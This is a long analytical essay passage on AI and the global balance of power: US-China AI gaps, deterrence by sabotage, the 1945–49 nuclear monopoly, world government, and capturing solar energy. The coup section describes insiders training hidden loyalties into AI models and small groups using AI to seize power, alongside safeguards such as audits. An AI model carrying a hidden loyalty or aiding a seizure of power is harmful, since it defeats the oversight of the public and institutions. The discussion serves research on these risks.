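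Trade would spread physical technology too. Suppose American companies have the best AI but most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. The companies will make the most money by selling their AI's advice abroad, so German workers might use it to build robots in a German factory. Those robots would then build more robots there. If several American companies compete for the business, the Germans may even keep most of the profit. To stop the technology from spreading this way, Washington would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer, and American companies would lose some of the business to Chinese suppliers.

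Secrets might become easier to keep during an intelligence explosion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that if AIs do all the research, no human employees will know anything worth leaking and no human spy can join the team. This is persuasive for software secrets. But a software explosion may level off while factories still need years to expand, and followers could use those years to obtain AI that is nearly as good.

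Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He suggests this effort might come from an American-led bloc that wants to leave authoritarian countries behind, or from a small group that has seized power inside the leading country. An economic lead might also be temporary, because followers can catch up once the leader runs out of things to invent, unless the leader has already claimed the solar system's resources.

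Secrecy would be easier for a company than for a country, because a company has no domestic competitors to restrain. Davidson calculates that a company with $1 trillion of physical capital would have to double it every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He first thought growth that fast was unlikely, since he expected capital to double about once a year just after AGI. He later decided it would be more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. Any government would have strong reasons to intervene long before the ninth month.

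A coalition that acts on this argument also sets a dangerous precedent for itself. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to form the first coalition. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop them, because a shared ideology might hold a coalition together and a single country's government can prevent its regions from breaking away. AI might also let partners make binding promises never to split.

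All of this depends on growth accelerating, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed it up significantly. The research institute RAND simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but without further acceleration it would not let one country outproduce the rest of the world in that time. If the United States alone gained those 3.8 points while everyone else grew at 2% a year, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 41% in twenty years, leaving other countries with most of the world economy.

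### Sabotage by rivals

Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries might use force to stop the leader, but Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on it. They argue that a superpower would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. Every superpower can expect this, so they conclude that none should try to build superintelligence. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

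The sabotage could escalate. Spies would find out what a rival was training, then insiders or hackers might corrupt the data or quietly degrade the run so that the finished model performed poorly. Training is unpredictable enough that the victim might never be sure anyone had interfered. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre would not help much, according to the paper. Construction would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

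*Superintelligence Strategy* describes superpowers as already being in a regime of mutual sabotage threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says only that such a regime "may be a default". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also prefers deterrence to racing, but warns that AI may improve surveillance and cyberdefence until covert sabotage no longer works. Missile strikes would then be the only remaining threat, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable". A state would have to choose between accepting its rival's lead and bombing a nuclear power.

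Deterrence also depends on rivals being able to see what they want to deter. Satellites can spot a huge new training centre, but the last steps towards a decisive lead might be software improvements on machines that also answer customers' questions. Rivals would find it even harder to respond to economic growth, since nobody knows what share of world output would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. Inspections would help with training centres, but rivals would still have to agree on which projects are dangerous.

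Even perfect deterrence would not protect open societies from gradual absorption. It would make one interrupting event less likely, which would lower the event rate *k* but leave the absorption rate *h* unchanged. It would also protect established autocracies from a leading democracy just as it protected democracies from a leading autocracy. Deterrence is appealing because it gives open societies time, but this helps only if they use it to make themselves harder to capture.

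### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical precedent is the United States' monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. During those four years, Americans discussed both giving up the monopoly and fighting to keep it.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines onward, and inspect every country. No great power could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before inspections began, and it would not give up its veto. Under either timetable, one side had to make itself vulnerable and trust the other to keep its promise. The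 commission approved Baruch's plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because it could not work without Soviet consent.

Others wanted to use the monopoly before it disappeared. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, as proposing preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though historians disagree about whether he wanted an attack or only the threat of one. Some American officers also favoured preventive war. President Truman's government never adopted the idea, and its main strategic review, NSC 68, rejected it in 1950.

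The US government's actions were much less dramatic. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin that summer, it moved bombers to Britain as a warning but relied on cargo planes to supply the city. During the four years when only an open society had atomic bombs, autocracy still spread across half of Europe, as communist parties took complete control of countries including Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

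The monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence expected. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. But Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied it closely. This supports Davidson's worry about diffusion, since the United States could not keep the design secret even with a wartime security system built to protect it.

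The United States probably never had a decisive lead over the Soviet Union, so its restraint does not show that democracies would leave such a lead unused. A few dozen atomic bombs, carried by vulnerable aircraft, could have killed enormous numbers of Soviet citizens without defeating the Soviet army in Europe. Still, a democratic government declined to fight a terrible war to make a temporary lead permanent. A leader in AI might face a much easier choice if it could disarm its rivals without killing anybody, or outgrow them.

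An AI lead might also last longer, because AI can help design better AI and so widen an initial advantage. Atomic bombs had no such effect, so the American lead shrank as Soviet scientists caught up. This is the most important difference between the two cases, but it matters only if AI speeds up AI research enough for the leader to advance faster than rivals can copy its work.

### The gap between the United States and China

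The United States leads in AI, but estimates of its lead over China differ widely. Stanford University's AI Index report stated in April 2026 that the performance gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. But the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that the model, the most capable Chinese one it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the frontier. The tests that DeepSeek chose to publish implied a gap of about two months.

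Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one mathematics competition, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same score of 96%, which is too close to the maximum to reveal much difference between them. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Unpublished tests are more informative because developers cannot train for them, and CAISI chose its set of tests before seeing the results. Its overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. CAISI is part of the US government, but Epoch AI, which belongs to neither government, also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023, by an average of seven months and a range of four to fourteen.

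The pattern recurred in July with Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that it had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the best American models at designing the visible parts of websites. But hacking ability is far more relevant to a military lead than web design, and on tests of hacking Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

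How much an eight-month lead matters depends on how fast progress is. If two economies are identical except that one runs eight months behind the other, the leader is under 2% larger when output doubles every 30 years, about 60% larger when it doubles every year, and 256 times larger when it doubles every month. Similarly, if the leader in AI research starts an intelligence explosion eight months early and progress runs at ten times the normal rate, it will be ahead by almost seven years of progress at today's pace when its rival begins. The present gap is therefore far from a decisive lead, but an intelligence explosion that did not soon level off could turn it into one.

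Chips may matter more than models, because they limit how many copies of a model a country can run, and therefore the size of its AI workforce. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented them in data centres elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a rule against this practice that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also need additional licences because buyers might divert the chips.

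Chinese companies depend heavily on rented computing. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the company expects to need twelve months or more if it loses all overseas access. US restrictions have already delayed a flagship model from another Chinese developer, Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that the gap with American models could reach nine months, which would still be within its range since 2023. The United States also has an advantage in funding. Caixin Global (2026) cited Stanford's figure of $285.9 billion for American private investment in AI.

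US chip export controls may eventually defeat their own purpose. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said the controls limit China's access to chips for now but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. A Chinese chip industry could remove the American advantage before it matters if AGI is decades away, though even a short-term advantage may be enough if AGI is two years away.

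The dispute over distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, is about the spread of AI capabilities. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Chinese military researchers have done similar work with outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026).

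An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too. American companies could widen their lead considerably by detecting and blocking bulk requests if the official is right, but the gain would be smaller and probably temporary if the other two are, because Chinese engineers would still have their own skills. AsiaOne noted that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, so a developer that relied on it entirely would remain behind.

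### Who would gain

If an autocracy gained a decisive lead and used it, the gradual spread of AI autocracy would end because its rulers could impose global lock-in directly. If an open society gained one, it could protect other open societies from invasion, deny surveillance technology to would-be dictators and perhaps force existing autocracies to reform. But it would have to choose to do so, and the United States did rather little to stop autocracy from spreading while it had a nuclear monopoly. A state or bloc that merely outgrew its rivals might leave their regimes in place permanently, with little economic weight.

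Given the present gap, if anyone gains a decisive lead soon, it will probably be the United States or a group of countries around it. That is reassuring only if the leader remains an open society. An AI-enabled coup there would give a small group the leader's power over the whole world, and no foreign country would be strong enough to reverse it.

Such a coup could begin in several ways. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with obedient machines. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider someone inside an AI company who trains a hidden loyalty into its models, which could pass it on to the successors they help to build. Once the army and the ministries used those models, a few people who held no public office could control them. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than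 its opponents.

Such a coup could look like ordinary modernisation until the conspirators gave their orders, and by then few people would be left who could refuse illegal ones. The safeguards the three authors recommend are meant to make refusal possible again. Developers can train AI systems to refuse to help with a seizure of power, independent auditors can search for hidden loyalties, and governments can give several institutions access to the best systems so that no single office has a monopoly.

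Pursuing a decisive lead makes some of these safeguards harder to keep. Stopping diffusion means working in secret, controlling companies centrally and giving only a few people access to the best models, and a conspirator would want the same conditions. Davidson names a group that has already staged a coup as among the most likely to try to stop diffusion. The holder of a decisive lead is therefore more likely to be autocratic than a comparison of today's leading countries would suggest. For example, if an open society had a 75% chance of beating an autocracy to the lead, but a 20% chance of falling to a coup in the process, autocrats would end up with the lead 40% of the time.

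A bloc of open societies would be safer than a single leader in this respect. No member would need to produce half of world output, and if conspirators seized one government, the others could cut off its chip supply and defend themselves. That protection depends on each member controlling its own forces rather than sharing one military AI.

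## A single world government forms

A world government is a single authority that can make and enforce decisions over all states. Once one took effect, open societies would no longer exist as separate states that could fall to autocracy one by one, so gradual absorption would end. States could create a world government by agreement, or one state could conquer the rest. It could also grow out of the first project to build AGI, if that project became so powerful that its governing board in effect ruled everyone.

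Conquest and an all-powerful AGI project both require a decisive lead first, so only an agreement between states of comparable strength adds to the event rate *k*. But however it forms, a world government could either protect open societies or complete global lock-in.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses a broader term, "singleton", for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of the world it governs. A singleton need not be a government. According to the EA Forum, humanity only has to behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton, so a single AI system that ran everything could be one.

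A world government is not necessarily a singleton. A loose federation that could not stop its members from leaving, or a general from seizing its capital, would fail Bostrom's first condition. If the federation broke up after a century, its former members could start falling to autocracy again, so it would only have postponed absorption.

### Agreement and conquest

World government by agreement was a serious political cause for a few years after 1945. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes several plans. Albert Einstein wanted a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and the United World Federalists wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation that could control armaments. In 1949 Clarence Streit's Atlantic Union Committee proposed a union of democracies, which other countries could join once they had representative government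 and protected individual liberty. Soviet leaders rejected universal federation as an attempt to impose American capitalism, and they rejected the union of democracies as an anti-Soviet alliance. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the campaign had mostly died out by the 1950s because neither superpower would trust a common authority while its rival had atomic bombs.

The European Union is the most successful modern example of peaceful unification. Caplan, an economist, wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that western and central Europe had moved "perhaps half-way to regional government" without any conquest. He thought other regions might copy it, first as trading blocs and then as political unions, and that these might merge into a world government over a few centuries. But members of the European Union still control their own armies, and Britain has since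 left. To form a world government, states would have to give up both control of their armies and the right to leave.

Conquest has built many large states, but few have lasted. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, found that the median large state spent 130 years at more than half its peak size, and that this figure had not changed in 5,000 years. A conqueror today would also have to survive nuclear retaliation. Even peaceful leadership by one dominant state may have reached its limit. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* notes that leading states have grown larger relative to the world over time, but that no state is now large enough to replace the United States.

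### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that states will eventually unite, whether or not anyone plans it. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He starts from the claim that people and groups want recognition, meaning that others accept them as having standing and rights of their own. Groups denied it will struggle for it. Meanwhile, states with no authority above them keep arming against one another, which makes war more destructive. A great power can ignore the demands of weaker peoples that cannot hurt it, but this gets harder as dangerous weapons spread. Wendt expects the struggle to continue until an authority over all states can enforce recognition for everyone.

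He describes five stages, each of which responds to the instability of the one before:

1. A system of states with no common authority.
2. A society of states that accept some common rules.
3. A world society whose members expect to settle disputes peacefully.
4. Collective security, in which all members defend any member under attack.
5. A world state that can make binding decisions about the use of force.

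Wendt's last stage, a world state, could be fairly loose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it could leave national armies, cultures and economies in place, and it would not need a single leader with the final say.

Wendt calls his argument teleological because it explains a process by the end towards which it tends. A dog embryo, for example, becomes a dog without trying to, unless disease or death interrupts its growth. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though he puts a question mark after the 200 and says his theory doesn't depend on the date. In a draft of *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, he guessed 100 years.

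Many of Wendt's critics accept that a world state could form but deny that it must. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt leaves too little room for human choice. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* argues more generally that institutions depend on the particular course of their history and so have no fixed endpoint. The political theorist Daniel Deudney agrees with Wendt that modern weapons give states a strong reason to unite, but he thinks they might tolerate their rivalry until it ends in nuclear war. Deudney's objection seems the most serious, because Wendt relies on the growing danger of war to push states together, and a war terrible enough to convince them all might leave nobody able to build a world state.

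Wendt also assumes that people without recognition will keep struggling for it, but a permanent AI autocracy could make their struggle hopeless and might even end their desire to struggle. MacAskill suggests in a 2025 essay for Forethought that a dictator with advanced technology could design a population to support the regime, and would then not need to watch the people. If this happened in enough countries, Wendt's process could stop at any of its first four stages.

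### Published dates for a single world state

Other researchers have extended long historical trends to estimate when the world might unify. Taagepera uses an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight than small ones. To calculate it, he squares each state's share of the world's land or people, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. For example, four states with shares of 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% have an effective number of 3. Over 5,000 years, the effective number fell from nearly a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. Taagepera calculated that if these trends continued, a single state would form around the year 4000.

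*How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) puts the date of a single world government at about 3700 by area and 5000 by population. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) tracks the growth of the world's largest state and finds that it would cover all land around 4400 and include all people around 5300. Combining the two approaches gives about 4600.

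A forum post, *One World Government by 2150*, estimates a far earlier date by extrapolating the record number of voters in a single election. That record has doubled about every 30 years for five centuries, and it reached 642 million in India's 2024 election. If the trend continues, it will match the world's population around 2150.

The table compares some of these dates with gradual absorption. Its last two columns show the expected share of today's open societies that would have become permanent AI autocracies by each date.

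| Basis for the date | Single world state | Share fallen at 1% a year | Share fallen at 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendt's guess | 2103–2203 | 54–83% | 0.8–1.8% |
| Largest elections | 2150 | 71% | 1.2% |
| Number of states, by area | 3700 | nearly all | 15% |
| Combined trends | 4600 | nearly all | 23% |
| Largest state, by population | 5300 | nearly all | 28% |

At 1% a year, complete absorption takes 508 years on average. A world state on Wendt's schedule would form well before then, though too late for most open societies. The earliest of Taagepera and Nemčok's dates would be more than a thousand years too late. At 1% a century, a world state would interrupt absorption even if it formed on the latest date in the table.

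None of these dates deserves much trust, since they range from 2103 to 5300 depending mostly on what the researcher chose to count. An election record can grow because a country's population grows or more people get the vote, even if no countries unite. Taagepera and Nemčok's trends rest on far more data, but actual figures don't fit them closely. They find that the effective number of states by population tends to be the square root of the number by area. Taagepera's figure by area was 24, which implies about 5 by population, but his figure by population was 15, so people were much less concentrated in a few large states than the rule implies. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that projections are not predictions, and that a single century has often changed the number and size of states completely.

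### The first AGI project as a world government

Unification could come much sooner if AGI causes an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note they describe as work in progress. If people can align AGI reliably, the first project to build it must decide what rules the AGI will follow and who can interpret or change them. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and every later system it helped build.

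If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might soon be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project would then be a world government, though nobody had founded one. The board could still give power back, for example by publishing its models, but no one could force it to.

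MacAskill and Hadshar think that whether AI could give one country enough of an advantage to dominate the others depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how much of it happens inside a single project. Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the others. Caplan replied that modern communications made it very unlikely that the first country could keep its monopoly for long enough. The rapid spread of AI models so far supports him, but a monopoly of a few months might be enough if AI were improving extremely quickly.

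The type of organisation running a project also affects how likely it is to end up ruling the world. A company is the least likely to do so, because its own government can monitor it and take it over by force. A government project has no such superior, although foreign governments could threaten war or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the main chip-producing countries would have even less to fear from outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend a coalition even though it is the kind of project most likely to become a world government, because they think that if some project is going to rule the world, a coalition is less likely than a single government to turn into a dictatorship. They stress that other considerations might outweigh this one.

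They would limit the coalition to democracies, partly because the United States would probably refuse to join a project that gave every country a say, and might then build AGI alone. They also argue that widening control from one person to a hundred million increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while widening it from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people increases it by only about one. This argument is flawed because it also implies that replacing one dictator with a committee of a hundred would be a bigger improvement than extending representation from the coalition to the whole world.

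Their evidence on public attitudes is more persuasive. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, only 31% did. This suggests that a global electorate might be more willing than the coalition's to accept an autocrat. But people who approve of a strong leader in a survey might not vote to abolish elections, and 31% is still a large minority in countries that are supposed to be safe.

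Each member would have a fixed share of the votes. If shares instead depended on population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, which AGI might make possible. The shares would be unequal, because giving each country one vote would give a person in any of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. Forethought acknowledges that initially fair shares could become very unfair as populations change.

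MacAskill and Hadshar also want the first charter to be temporary, so that its members can design a permanent government later with help from advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty, modelled on the early agreements of the satellite organisation Intelsat. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block a major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one.

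The treaty also provides physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut any of them down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds. These measures would matter a great deal if an autocrat took over the American government, because they would inherit its 52% of the votes.

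The temporary charter would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But if an intelligence explosion made progress ten times faster, those five years would bring 50 years of progress, which the leaders could use to make themselves impossible to remove. They could then reach lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each secure period to secure another twice as long. If the first period lasted ten years, ten periods would keep a world government's leaders in power for 10,230 years. With a 10% chance of failure in each period, they would get through all ten only 35% of the time. If that chance instead halved each period as their technology improved, they would succeed about 81% of the time, and later periods would add almost no further risk. An expiry date helps only if the other members can still enforce it by then.

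### Whether unification halts autocracy or completes it

If a democratic world government had the same 1% chance per year of becoming a permanent AI autocracy as each separate open society, it would last 100 years on average, whereas the last of 90 separate societies would fall after an average of 508 years. Unification would therefore bring global lock-in about five times sooner. The average person would be no more likely to live under autocracy in any given year than if the societies had stayed separate, but everyone would lose their freedom at once. To last as long on average as the 90 separate societies, the world government would need to reduce its risk to about 0.2% a year.

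Legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a similar calculation in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*. He says a 1% yearly risk of dictatorship adds up to 37% within a century, but 37% is the chance that democracy survives. The chance of dictatorship is 63%, which strengthens his argument. He also expects the yearly risk to be higher than 1%, since many of the world government's citizens would have little or no experience of democracy.

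Deudney argues that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so it could not use foreign threats to justify conscription, censorship and martial law, as rulers often do. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* treats this as a central reason to believe that such a government could remain small and federal. But terrorists, separatists or dangerous AI could provide other excuses for repression, and people might well create a world government because they feared such threats.

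If the world government became autocratic, no foreign army could remove it. Immanuel Kant worried about this in the eighteenth century. Rebels would have no foreign supporters and nowhere to hide, and nobody could escape to a freer country. Somin adds that people who can emigrate have a real choice between governments, while a single vote almost never changes the result of an election. A world government might make it easier to move between its provinces, but the same rulers would control all of them. A world government would also have a reason to forbid settlements in space, which might escape its control.

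Caplan argues that contact with freer countries weakened the faith of future leaders in twentieth-century totalitarian regimes, but that regimes that cut themselves off fell behind economically and militarily until their neighbours could overthrow them at little risk. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no freer countries to inspire doubt, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even make it safer, since its rulers could avoid all change instead of working out which changes were dangerous.

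Caplan adds that a few totalitarian states could also be stable together, like the three that fight endless wars in George Orwell's *1984*. None would offer the others' citizens a better example, and each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies. The later stages of gradual absorption might look much like this. But Caplan's argument depends on human officials who can lose faith in their regime. If AI systems replaced those officials, the example set by free countries would matter less, even in a divided world. Free countries nearby would then help mainly through their armies and their willingness to accept refugees.

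Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease in that time, and rises to 25% if that number drops to one. These figures imply at most a 20% chance that the world will unite during that period, since 25% of 20% is already 5%.

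Much of the contrast between 0.1% and 25% follows from the definition, which makes it a weaker argument against unification than it looks. A totalitarian world government can hardly exist while the world has as many independent countries as today, so the 0.1% figure has to be tiny. That figure does not cover a world of many separate AI autocracies, which is what gradual absorption would produce. The 25% figure is more informative, but it includes worlds that a totalitarian state has united by conquest, so the risk after a democratic agreement could be lower.

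Caplan calls all these figures guesses, and he made them before modern AI existed. He thought better surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule because the main threat to it came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He was more worried about brain scans, genetic screening and longer lives for dictators. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, he estimated 3% if parents kept control of reproduction and 10% if governments regulated the technology extensively. AI that replaced party officials could remove the secret sceptics much more directly, so 25% might now be too low. Caplan wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea that campaigns against global warming or asteroids might end in totalitarianism.

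### The argument that some technologies need global policing

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the best-known reason to accept these risks. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and governing itself. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* describes Bostrom's image of an urn of balls, each representing a possible invention. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it.

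In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterring governments would not be enough, because among billions of people a few would want to use such a bomb. Every country would need to find and stop them in advance, since one country's failure could endanger all the others. Bostrom therefore thinks a world this vulnerable would need far better preventive policing and far stronger global governance. He regards it as an open question whether our world is vulnerable in this way.

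Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making such scenarios more likely and warns against relying too much on governance. Somin argues that cooperation between a few major powers can solve most global problems. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 greatly reduced ozone-destroying pollution without a world government. But that comparison does not cover Bostrom's worst case, because a country that ignored the ozone treaty would have done only a little damage, while one that ignored home-made nuclear bombs could get millions of people killed.

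The hypothesis makes unification more likely, since governments that believed it would have a strong reason to accept a common authority. It could also make unification more dangerous, because an authority that can watch everyone closely enough to stop any bomb-maker can also stop any opposition. Caplan feared that exaggerated warnings of disaster might lead to world government and then to totalitarianism, though he accepted that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is truly doomed without decisive action. Judging that trade-off well requires knowing what the dangerous technology is and how likely it is to arrive.

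### AI-enforced treaties and present diplomacy

States might be able to control dangerous technologies without merging into a single state. They could use the AI-enforced treaties that MacAskill proposes, provided each country can check what the other's military and police AIs are aligned to. Inspectors would have to work out an AI's aims from its neural weights, which nobody can yet do reliably. Forethought suggests that both sides would often want such a treaty because it would spare them the damage of war and economic conflict.

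For example, a narrow treaty could ban home-made nuclear weapons while leaving each country with its own government. People could still emigrate, and free countries could still set an example to others. But if every country's forces obeyed the same treaty, the world might in effect be a singleton without being a single state. Much would also depend on the terms, since two dictators could use such a treaty to protect each other from revolution, and a promise by open societies never to interfere in other countries could make existing autocracies permanent.

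Diplomacy is still very far from producing a world government. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, with a channel for discussing incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that neither government's written statements mentioned this agreement.

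On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader agreement on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. It would not put armies or police under a common authority. A promise to keep humans in control of AI also offers little protection against AI autocracy, since a dictator could keep that promise while commanding an obedient AI army.

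## People or machines spread rapidly into space

A world government or an AI-enforced treaty could settle who rules the Earth, but only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. A state or company that captured a large part of the rest could become far more powerful than all of today's governments combined. That would probably end gradual absorption by putting one actor in charge of everybody. Settling other stars would do nearly the opposite, because distance makes central control slow. A message to the nearest star and back takes about eight and a half years, so a ruler on Earth could not direct a colony there from day to day or quickly send help to put down a rebellion.

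### Capturing the Sun's energy

Both kinds of expansion depend on self-replicating industry, meaning machines that mine raw materials and build more machines like themselves. In the solar system, such machines could build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The first collectors would power the mining and manufacture of more collectors, so the swarm would grow exponentially.

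Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how to build a complete swarm out of the planet Mercury. Large, light mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells, which would beam power back to the mines. Their calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into usable power.
2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
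3. A tenth of the available energy goes into throwing material off the planet.
4. Turning that material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable.

On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg were investigating why no aliens have reached us, so they asked what physics allows rather than forecasting what anyone will do. They say only that the necessary AI and self-replicating machines could plausibly exist within the next few millennia.

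The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, while humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. At one-third efficiency, 0.1% of a complete swarm of solar collectors would supply about 6 billion times as much power as humanity uses now, or 730,000 times as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A forum essay on space governance gives a figure of 700 million times for 0.1% of a swarm, but that is roughly the ratio of a complete swarm's output to the sunlight reaching the Earth. The mistake hardly affects the argument, because far less than 0.1% would be enough to transform the balance of power. Collectors covering about 6,600 square kilometres near Mercury's orbit, an area slightly larger than Delaware, would match humanity's energy use.

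Waste heat is a serious problem for the 31-year schedule. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all the Sun's power went to Mercury and became heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin. If the work produced as much heat as the energy used to lift material off the planet, and the surface had to stay below 4,000 kelvin, removing all of Mercury would take at least 53 years. With a limit of 2,000 kelvin, around the melting point of Mercury's rock and iron, it would take about 850 years.

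But building the collectors doesn't require taking all of Mercury apart. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for collectors that average half a millimetre of iron, although they expect most of the surface to be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Enough film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would have about 0.1% of Mercury's mass, not counting supports, and the asteroid belt contains seven times the film's mass. Asteroids are also small and scattered, so they lose heat easily. The heat objection therefore rules out the fastest version of one design but barely weakens the general idea.

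### How much a head start is worth

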